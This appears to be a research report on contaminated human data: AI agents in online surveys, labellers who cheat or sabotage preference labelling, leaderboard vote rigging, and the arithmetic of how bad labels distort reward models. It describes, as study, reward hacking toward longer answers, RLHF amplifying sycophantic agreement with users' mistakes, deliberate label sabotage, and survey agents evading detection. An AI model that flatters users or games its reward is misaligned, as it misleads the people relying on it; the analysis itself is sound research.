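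Prolific uses the results to sell its services. Its chief executive cites them in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), which also offers to refund customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. The letter puts the cost of a good-quality respondent at $8.26 on panels like Prolific's and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Of the findings, that comparison favors Prolific most. The low agent rates favor it less, because they apply to its competitors too, and a company selling a detector would gain more from finding many agents on its rivals' panels. But every survey company benefits if customers believe that online research is safe.

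### A second count with a higher result

An independent team published a different estimate in October 2026, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The team tried 12 tests for AI on several agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, supervised by research assistants. Some tests were useless because people often failed them or agents rarely did. The team kept the best five and counted any respondent who failed at least one as possible AI. All the commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one, but so did 2.4% of the people.

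The last column of the table corrects for this false-alarm rate by subtracting 2.4 points from the share who failed and dividing the result by 0.976. This assumes that the tests catch every agent.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 9% |
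| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% | 40% |

In both studies, Mechanical Turk was by far the worst, but Zhang and colleagues' rates are several times higher than those from Gordon's team. Their samples are small. The 6.0% for Prolific is 12 people, and the difference from the in-person group could be chance.

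The tests also differ in what they detect. Prolific's detector looks for automated browsers, while the five tests include checking typing patterns and planting instructions in invisible text that only software should read. A person who copies a question into a chatbot may copy the invisible instruction with it. Seven of the 12 people who failed on Prolific did so only when the team added the first invisible-text test. Some respondents counted as possible agents were therefore probably people consulting a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people at home may look up or paste answers in ways that supervised people would not.

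This would also explain another of their results. Respondents who failed a test rated using AI for surveys as more ethical than those who passed did, with averages of 2.47 and 1.04. Once the team removed those who failed, Mechanical Turk workers were no longer significantly more tolerant of AI than the in-person group. But people who use chatbots for surveys would presumably defend the practice too, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a person or an agent gave them.

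The team invited independent experts to build better agents, to find out whether such agents might be going undetected. Six of the experts did not know which tests the survey contained, and the tests detected all their agents. A seventh knew every test and could practise on the survey. This expert's agent was never detected, although the expert did not try to get past one of the five tests, because that would have broken the rules of web browsers. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

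Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are too slow and expensive to be a common problem. This is convincing for people who want the fee, since they would lose more than $5 per survey, but that loss would not deter someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324 to run, and their accounts would probably be the main expense. Running costs are also likely to fall, and Westwood's simpler agent cost about five cents per survey.

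### What would settle the rate

The main unknown is how many agents the detectors miss on live platforms. Suppose a detector flags 1% of respondents and never flags a person. If it catches every agent, 1% of respondents are agents, but if it catches only one in five, the true rate is 5%. Prolific and Zhang's team both measured the catch rate with agents they had built or chosen themselves, which may not resemble those a fraudster would use.

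A platform could measure it properly by letting outside researchers try to enrol known agents and removing those agents' answers before customers received the data. The researchers would count how many agents got accounts, how many received surveys and how long each lasted before the company noticed. That would answer the question about managed panels that Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood left open. It would also partly meet Westwood's objection to the closed detector, because outsiders can measure how well a detector works without knowing how it works. Prolific has a reason to keep the detector's workings secret, since the only agent that was never detected in Zhang and colleagues' tests was the one whose designer knew them.

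Researchers would also need to check who the respondents are. Video calls can help, because an operator with 50 accounts can't easily appear as 50 different people. Litman's team made such calls to Mechanical Turk respondents, but only to suspicious ones. Calling a random sample of respondents who passed every test would be more informative, because it could reveal agents that the detectors had missed.

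The measurements would need repeating often. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he used to be fairly confident predicting a year ahead in online sampling, but no longer felt able to predict even a couple of months ahead.

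## Contractors and public voters who rate AI answers

People who rate AI answers can cheat in the same ways as survey workers, but researchers have studied them much less. An academic can buy survey answers and test them, whereas most preference labels stay inside the companies that pay for them. Most of the evidence about paid labellers therefore comes from journalists, leaked documents and the workers themselves.

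### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two investigations of contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of replies. Under one guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors also steer ChatGPT away from flattery and presenting itself as human.

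The second article, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), covers a wider range of OpenAI projects, which can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. Some of these contractors consulted chatbots, as some survey workers do. Two of the three people Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects said contractors had lost their jobs for it. One said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" of contractors in a group of thousands had been caught. A contractor who admitted using AI for "a little boost" shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes the article at length.

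Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits labellers for AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It did not say whether it discards that person's earlier work.

The dismissals show that some labellers used AI, but not how many. Contractors often post answers in a Slack channel and ask whether AI wrote them, and one told Cox that "usually the answer is yes". But they only post answers that already look suspicious, and the replies are other contractors' guesses.

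### How reviewers look for AI use

One of the documents that Cox obtained sets out rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero because the tools "are not reliable", which fits GPTZero's poor results in the 2023 summarising experiment. They also may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct their grammar. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

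Reviewers must also not tell contractors why they are suspected, because contractors who know the clues can avoid them. But this means a contractor who simply likes dashes can't answer the accusation. Mistakes do happen. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that the data supplier Scale AI left publicly accessible. They labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others whom the company had "mistakenly banned".

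Most of the clues are in written text, which a preference label alone doesn't include. Project Lily's contractors write plenty of text because they have to summarise and critique, but they could still let a chatbot choose the best reply and then write the critique themselves.

### The contractor who chose the worst answers

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes tried to sabotage the training, either by choosing outputs at random without paying attention or by deliberately choosing the worst one.

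Deliberately choosing the worst answer takes more effort than clicking at random, because the contractor has to read the answers first. Zhang, Pang and colleagues thought it impractical for ordinary workers to flip labels this way, but this contractor seems to have had a motive other than the fee. In the interview, as quoted by Slashdot, the contractor said the work "does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

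The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating results too. The effect depends on how the developer uses the labels. If several people label each pair and the majority decides, the others will usually outvote one saboteur, but nobody can do so if each pair gets only one label. In a project with 300 equally busy labellers, one person who always chose the worse answer would flip about 0.3% of the labels.

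We can't estimate how common sabotage is from one anonymous person's account. Cox's articles also invite workers to get in touch, and those with something to confess may be more likely to do so than those who rate answers carefully. The article doesn't link the sabotage to OpenAI or any other developer.

### Spam and rented accounts at Scale AI

The most detailed allegations about a data supplier concern Scale AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation that drew on internal documents and former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted large amounts of what the documents called "spam" to a Scale AI programme that trained Google's models. The spam included gibberish, false information and text written by a chatbot.

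Work on the programme, called Bulba Experts, often required an advanced degree. But a former manager who reviewed contractors' work said that nobody checked their qualifications, and recalled that another team once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's group. Many spammers were still paid, and some who were caught came back by hiding their location. Scale AI's memos and guidelines called for excluding all contractors from some countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. The company also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use such tools.

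Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before customers received the data. Spam could have been common among submissions and much rarer in what Google received. If 20% of submissions are bad, and a supplier's checks remove 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, then 5% of what the customer receives is bad. Neither rate is public for the Google project.

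Other workers rent or buy someone else's account. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays people according to the country they live in, so an account in Europe or North America is worth more than one in Kenya. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in groups that trade these accounts. One trader claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day. When the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, they spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said he already worked on a Canadian account and that its owner gave him half the money.

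The reporters also paid $100 for an account they never received, so the number of advertisements probably exaggerates the number of accounts that buyers receive. Advertisements are certainly common, though. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider reported them.

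AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it checks their behaviour for fraud and deactivates accounts where necessary. One man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks do catch some people.

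A labeller on a rented account may still do careful work. The man with the Canadian account said that good work kept an account open. The false location shouldn't matter for a mathematics problem, but it could if the developer wants to know whether a reply sounds natural to Canadians. Account sharing also makes bad labels harder to trace, because a supplier that tracks an account's quality over months may be averaging the work of several people.

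### Pay, time limits and job security

Labellers' pay varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports $150 an hour or more for specialists such as lawyers, programmers and investment bankers. At the low end, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

Many of them effectively earn less than their hourly rate because they spend time at the computer waiting for tasks. About two-thirds waited at least three hours a week and 26% waited more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waited another eight hours unpaid would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

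Many also worked under time limits, and more than half of those given an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These conditions give workers a reason to guess or ask a chatbot, even if they would prefer to do the work properly, but the survey doesn't show how many people guess. It comes from a union that campaigns for better conditions, and its 160 respondents may not be typical.

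Better pay gives a labeller more to lose, but it also gives unqualified people a stronger reason to pretend to be experts. Well-paid work can still be insecure. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals. Someone who could lose the job at any time without an explanation has less reason to build a record of careful work.

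How employers enforce their rules may also push people towards guessing. One contractor told Cox that using AI is "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. If so, a tired labeller risks less by clicking at random than by asking a chatbot, even though the chatbot's choice would often be closer to an honest one.

### Public votes that rank chatbots

Some people rate AI answers for free. The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then names the models and uses the votes to rank them with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model.

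Arena also publishes some of its voting data for researchers and shares conversations with companies that develop models. Researchers have used data from open platforms like this to train reward models, so a false vote can affect those models as well as the ranking. A high rank is valuable publicity for an AI company, and people bet on the rankings in prediction markets, so some voters have a stake in the result.

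Three studies from 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. All three used copies of the site's past votes, so they did not affect the real ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, used about 1.7 million votes to simulate attacks on a leaderboard of AI models. An attacker must first identify which model wrote an unnamed reply, which the researchers did with more than 95% accuracy. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of eight cases. Moving the fifth model to first place took 3,127. The simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared, so those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts.

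In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, while the other study needed at least 10,000 prompts to move a model up one place. They needed far fewer prompts because they used every vote, including those between other models. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also affect the rank of a third. For instance, a past win over a model counts for more if that model goes on to beat others.

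A thousand false votes would be only about 0.06% of 1.7 million, but they can matter because models ranked next to each other often have almost equal scores, like the candidates in the close election polls that Westwood used. Those votes would probably make no noticeable difference to a reward model trained on the whole dataset.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested careless votes as well as dishonest ones, using a smaller public set of 55,000 votes. In one test they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones. In another, 10% were dishonest and favoured a chosen model. The table shows where three models ranked among the 64 in the data.

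| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% dishonest votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

The random votes moved one model up five places and another down five. Random clicking favours no model, so the moves were probably chance reshuffling among models with similar scores and few votes. The dishonest votes moved all three models up.

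### How the site responded

Both teams that worked with the 1.7 million votes had warned the site in August and September 2024. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot protection, limits on how much each person could vote, and checks for unusual voting patterns. It worked with the researchers to add more defences, including a login and Google's reCAPTCHA.

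In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts to the live site and cast votes. They report that it got past the bot protection and reCAPTCHA. They voted only for ties to avoid corrupting the data, and they did not establish whether the site would have filtered out the votes later. Logins and voting limits make an attack more expensive, but the researchers who worked with the site acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could hire real people to vote.

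Careless votes are harder to count than coordinated ones. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way of estimating how many visitors vote carelessly. Disagreement between voters doesn't reveal it, because honest people can disagree so much that a random vote doesn't stand out. The researchers asked four committed computer science students with unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style. The students' agreement was low, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.27.

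Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it sells human labels and so has an interest in criticising free ones. It complains that voters reward emojis and bold headings over correct answers. That may be a good reason not to train a model on the votes, but they aren't contaminated if visitors honestly prefer the answers with emojis.

### No published contamination rate

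No AI developer is known to publish a contamination rate for its preference labels. Mercor, Scale AI and Outlier all told journalists about their safeguards but gave no figures on how well those safeguards work.

The 1% rate of AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific is a poor estimate of the rate among labellers. Labellers do longer tasks, which could make their rate higher, but their work is reviewed more closely, which could make it lower.

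A developer could publish the share of labels it discards and how often its labellers fail gold pairs, without revealing which clues its reviewers look for. Those figures would reflect only the problems it found, so a developer that checks thoroughly could look worse than one that checks very little. Each developer therefore has a reason not to publish first.

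## How a contamination rate changes what a reward model learns

Even without a published contamination rate, some arithmetic shows what a given rate would do to a reward model. The simplest case is one pair of AI answers, A and B, that many people label. Suppose honest labellers choose A with probability p. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, read p as the share of the whole population that prefers A, so people who choose B aren't making a mistake. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the difference between the two scores, or the gap, that fits this share:

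gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Bad labels change the share of labels that prefer one response over another, and training fits the gap between the two responses' reward scores to whatever share is in the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the best-fitting reward model reproduces the contaminated share rather than the share honest labels would give.

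### Label flips and random clicking

If a share ε of the labels are label flips, A keeps most of the votes from people who prefer it and gains a few from people who prefer B:

share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

If instead a share c of labellers click at random, A gets half of their votes:

share for A = (1 − c)p + c/2

The two formulas give the same result when ε is half of c, so 20% random clicking does the same damage as 10% label flips. This is because half of all random clicks match the answer an honest labeller would have chosen.

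The table shows what happens to four preferences of different strengths. The 10% and 30% columns also apply to 20% and 60% random clicking.

| Honest share for A | Honest gap | Share with 10% flips | Gap with 10% flips | Share with 30% flips | Gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 | 68% | 0.75 |
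| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 | 70% | 0.83 |

Flips shrink the gap most when the preference is strong. With 10% of votes flipped, the gap shrinks by 20% in the first row, 25% in the second, 38% in the third and 54% in the last. The gap depends on the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, and a few extra votes for B change that ratio much more when B had hardly any. Flips raise B's votes from 5 in 100 to 14 when the honest share is 95%, but only from 40 to 42 when it is 60%.

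Flips also limit how large the gap can get. Even if every honest labeller prefers A, 10% flips leave a 90:10 split and a gap of 2.20, barely more than the 2.11 that a 99% preference gives with the same flips. A reward model trained on such labels would therefore give an answer that everyone rejects, such as one with dangerous medical advice, too small a penalty compared with an answer that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

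*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early RLHF paper, assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people occasionally slip even when the choice is obvious. Half of those random answers would still favor the better option, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% of the answers. Under this assumption, the predicted share of votes for the better answer is at most 95%, however large the gap in scores, so a few stray votes no longer force the two scores close together.

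### How many more labels a developer needs

Subtracting one half from both sides of the flip formula shows what happens to A's lead:

share for A − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. Near a tie, the gap shrinks by almost the same factor, so with 10% of labels flipped it keeps about 80% of its size (first row of the table).

As with the weakened effects in the Mechanical Turk experiments, a smaller lead takes more labels to detect. At a flip rate of ε, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.56 at 10% flips and 6.25 at 30%. Suppose honest labellers prefer A by 55% to 45%. Without contamination, it takes about 384 labels before the 95% margin of error is as small as A's lead. With 10% flips it takes about 600, and with 30% about 2,400. The number rises to 25 times the original at 40% flips and 100 times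 at 45%.

For random clicking, the factor is 1/(1 − c)², the same as for participants who ignored the treatment in an experiment.

Mathematical work on language-model training gives similar results. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for a known flip rate, ε. The upper limit on its error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so keeping that limit constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds that the number of labels must grow at least this fast, and that it starts higher when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are close together.

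These figures make more sense for a type of comparison, such as blunt versus gentle replies to people asking about their health, than for a single pair of answers. A developer is unlikely to buy 2,400 labels for one pair, and a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs.

### Honest disagreement looks the same

A split in preference labels can hide a lot of contamination. In an example from Cai and Li, a 60:40 split can mean that every labeller is careful and 60% prefer A, or that everyone prefers A but 80% of the labels are random clicks.

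Published figures for noise in preference data are a poor guide to contamination. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% for real datasets, and Im and Li cite more than 25% for a widely used Anthropic dataset. But Wang's team assumes that the true preference in each pair is certain, so an honest minority vote counts as noise.

Labellers can disagree often even when none of them are bad. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyzes a case where a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and their true scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, they choose the higher-scoring answer only about 67% of the time. The remaining third of the labels look wrong, but they come from careful people judging pairs that are often close.

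Real labellers also disagree most on the hard cases. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok material for hostility to immigrants. Pairs of labellers agreed 91–95% of the time on clear-cut topics but 56–69% on contested ones such as border control, though some contested topics had as few as ten items.

### When the order of two answers survives

A developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several answers needs only their order to be correct. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* makes this argument for selection in general, because any scores that rank the answers correctly lead to the same choice.

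With uniform flips, the better answer in a labelled pair still ranks higher as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, because 1 − 2ε is positive. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% the order reverses. Random clicking alone can't reverse it, since even 100% random clicking only produces an even split. Im and Li prove a similar result for a simplified model of training. If the examples are well separated and labels are plentiful, errors on new examples stay close to zero until the flip rate approaches 50%.

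This explains how a reward model can still rank most test pairs correctly after the gaps between its scores have shrunk a lot, a result that *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found by deliberately flipping labels.

But the guarantee covers only pairs that people compare directly. Suppose labellers prefer A to C 95% of the time, B to D 80% of the time, and D to C 80% of the time, but nobody compares A with B. With honest labels, A is 2.94 above C and B is 2.77 above C (1.386 + 1.386), so A should rank first. With 10% of labels flipped, A is only 1.82 above C and B is 2.09 above it (1.046 + 1.046), so B ranks first. The flips were uniform and well below 50%, but they shrank A's single large gap more than B's two smaller gaps combined. More labels for the same three pairs would not help, but direct comparisons of A and B would.

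Developers who use reinforcement learning also need the gaps to be the right size, because a larger gap pushes the language model harder towards the better answer. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, they could compensate by training harder. But flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single adjustment restores them all. A developer who knew the flip rate could reverse the formula, and Wang's team builds that correction into training, but developers usually don't know the rate.

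### Labellers who always choose the longer answer

The mixture formula for polls, (1 − c)p + cq, covers all these cases. Here c is the share of bad labels, p is the rate at which honest labels choose A, and q is the rate at which bad labels do. For random clicking, q is one half, and for deliberate flipping, it is 1 − p. Bad labels do more damage when they all favour the answer that honest labellers like less.

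Suppose honest labellers prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time, and a share c of all labellers always choose the longer one without reading either. The shorter answer gets (1 − c) × 60% of the votes, which falls below half once c passes one sixth (about 16.7%). At 20%, the longer answer leads by 52% to 48%. If the same 20% clicked at random instead, the shorter answer would still lead by 58% to 42%.

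The tipping point is 1 − 1/(2p), so weaker honest preferences reverse much sooner:

| Honest share for the shorter answer | Share of "always longer" labellers that produces a tie |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3.8% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 47.4% |

Past the tipping point, extra labels don't help, just as a larger sample doesn't help a contaminated poll. Checking for clear mistakes may not reveal the problem, because it takes almost as much of this contamination as of uniform flips to reverse a 95% preference.

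Labellers can share a bias without being lazy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long hours on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. In one example, 20% of the labels come from people in this state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split becomes 53:47 in favour of that answer, and the reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12.

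The paper's numbers are invented, and it says there is little direct evidence about how preference labelling affects labellers. Most of the evidence it cites concerns content moderators. But the arithmetic applies to any habit that colleagues share, whatever its cause.

Shared conditions reduce the value of a large workforce. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels give the developer as much information as those of about 48 independent people. This correlation makes the average less precise, but it doesn't change the three-point lean, which would be there even if all 1,000 worked alone.

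### Labels supplied by a chatbot

When some labellers ask a chatbot which answer is better, q is the rate at which the chatbot chooses A. The reward model learns a blend of human and chatbot preferences. Where the two agree, the blend keeps the same ranking and can make the preference look stronger. If people prefer A 80% of the time and the chatbot prefers it 95% of the time, having 20% of labels come from the chatbot raises the share choosing A from 80% to 83% and the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.59.

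Where a chatbot's preferences differ from people's, the scores move towards the chatbot's. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a pair of answers on which 15 of 21 AI judges preferred the warmer, wordier answer, while four of seven people preferred the more direct one. Both groups agreed about which answer was warmer and which was more direct, so the difference came from how they weighted those qualities, not from the AI judges misreading the answers.

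If those shares held for everyone, the wordier answer would overtake the direct one once chatbots supplied more than 25% of the labels. That assumes labellers use a mixture of chatbots that split 15 to 6 in favour of the wordier answer. If they all used the same chatbot and it always chose the wordier answer, the threshold would be 12.5%. Seven people are far too few to show what people in general prefer, and one of the two answers was cut off in the source data, so the example only illustrates how the threshold works.

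Other comparisons suggest that such differences are common but hard to predict. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges and people had substantially different preferences when comparing long answers with citations, and that the differences varied by dataset. The AI judges sometimes responded to superficial features, such as an answer's length or the year of a cited work.

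A chatbot may also favour answers from models made by the same company. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. If it supplied 10% of the labels, it would raise the share of labels favouring those answers by 1.2 points, which a developer would have trouble noticing.

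### Contamination that varies by topic or language

So far we have assumed that the contamination rate is the same everywhere. In practice it probably varies, because some tasks are more tempting to hand to a chatbot, and a supplier may have few reviewers who can read a less common language.

Suppose a developer compares two models, X and Y, on equal numbers of coding and medical questions. Honest labellers prefer X on 70% of the coding questions and Y on 80% of the medical ones, so X wins 45% of all comparisons and Y is better overall. If the coding labels are clean but 30% of the medical labels are flipped, X's share of medical wins rises from 20% to 38%. X then wins 54% of all comparisons and looks like the better model. If 30% of the labels on both topics were flipped, X would win 48% and Y would still look better.

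Uneven contamination can also make training uneven. Suppose that speakers of two languages both prefer an accurate answer to a merely fluent one 80% of the time, but 5% of the labels are flipped in one language and 30% in the other. The reward model learns a gap of 1.21 in favour of accuracy in the first language and 0.49 in the second. The training signal for accuracy is less than half as strong in the second language, even though its speakers want accuracy just as much.

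Chatbot labels can have a similar effect on groups of people. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared AI labels with individual people's labels on three datasets. On one, the AI disagreed with Black labellers 38% of the time and with labellers from other ethnic groups 23–30% of the time. If those labellers had let the AI answer for them, the results would have misrepresented Black labellers' views most. The other two datasets showed no such difference.

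Conflicting labels may also change which features a reward model relies on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the models rely on irrelevant cues, such as text format. Those conflicts came from differences in what people prefer, but contamination confined to one topic could produce similar conflicts.

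### How optimisation magnifies a small lean

A gap of 0.12 looks harmless, since it corresponds to a 53:47 split. But developers don't simply reproduce the split. They train the language model to score as highly as it can, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training. For two answers to the same prompt, with a penalty of strength λ:

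new odds = old odds × e^(gap/λ)

If the language model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty λ is 1, a gap of 0.12 makes it give the favoured answer 53% of the time. This rises to 77% with a penalty of 0.1 and 92% with a penalty of 0.05. The labels are the same in all three cases, and only the strength of the optimisation differs.

Training magnifies honest preferences in the same way, so a small bias rarely determines whether a model gives a good answer or a terrible one. It matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good. A language model can phrase nearly any reply in several equally good ways, so a small bonus for length or flattery can affect a large share of what it writes.

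Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with something false that the user has said, but among the top-scoring 5% of answers, 60% do. If the developer generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will agree with the user's mistake about 34% of the time. With 64 answers to choose from, the winner nearly always comes from the top 5%, and the figure rises to about 59%. (This assumes that the agreeing answers are evenly spread within the top 5% and within the rest.)

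Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

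The experiment is good evidence that optimisation pushes a model towards the bias in its reward scores, here a bias towards agreement, but it doesn't show that bad labels caused that bias. Honest labellers may prefer supportive answers or share the user's mistake. A reward model can't distinguish a sincere preference for agreement from a careless habit of rewarding it, and training magnifies both.

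Answer length is a better-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this happens because longer answers reliably earn higher scores, so the language model writes more whether or not the extra text helps. Penalising length only partly fixes the problem. It can remove useful content, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that the language model may then exploit another feature that the scores favour.

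Uniform flips can also create a bias that the honest labels don't contain, because they weaken strong preferences the most. Suppose a language model writes ten answers that agree with a user's mistake, and labellers compare each with the same correction. Nine of the answers are vague and friendly, and 57% of honest labellers prefer them to the correction. The tenth is dangerous, and only 5% prefer it. On average, the reward model scores the agreeing answers 0.04 below the correction. With 10% flips, the dangerous answer loses much of its penalty while the friendly ones keep most of their advantage, so the average rises to 0.02 above the correction. If the ten answers are equally likely to begin with, a light round of training that would have made agreement slightly rarer now makes it slightly more common.

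## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

The formulas for label flips describe a reward model that fits its labels perfectly. Real reward models are trained on limited data and have inductive biases, so researchers also test contamination directly. They flip a known share of the labels in a dataset, train a model on the altered labels and compare it with one trained on the original labels. Unlike a developer with real bad labels, they know exactly which labels are bad.

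### Random flips in a public dataset

Wu ran such a test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of labelled chatbot answers, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. Wu trained the smaller model five times at each rate and the larger one three times to reduce the effect of chance. Every model then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed.

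A model's accuracy is the share of test pairs where it scores the labeller's chosen answer higher. Its score margin is how much higher that answer scores on average. The margin shrank much faster than the accuracy, falling to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy, which started at about 67%, and the link between an answer's length and its score.

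| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

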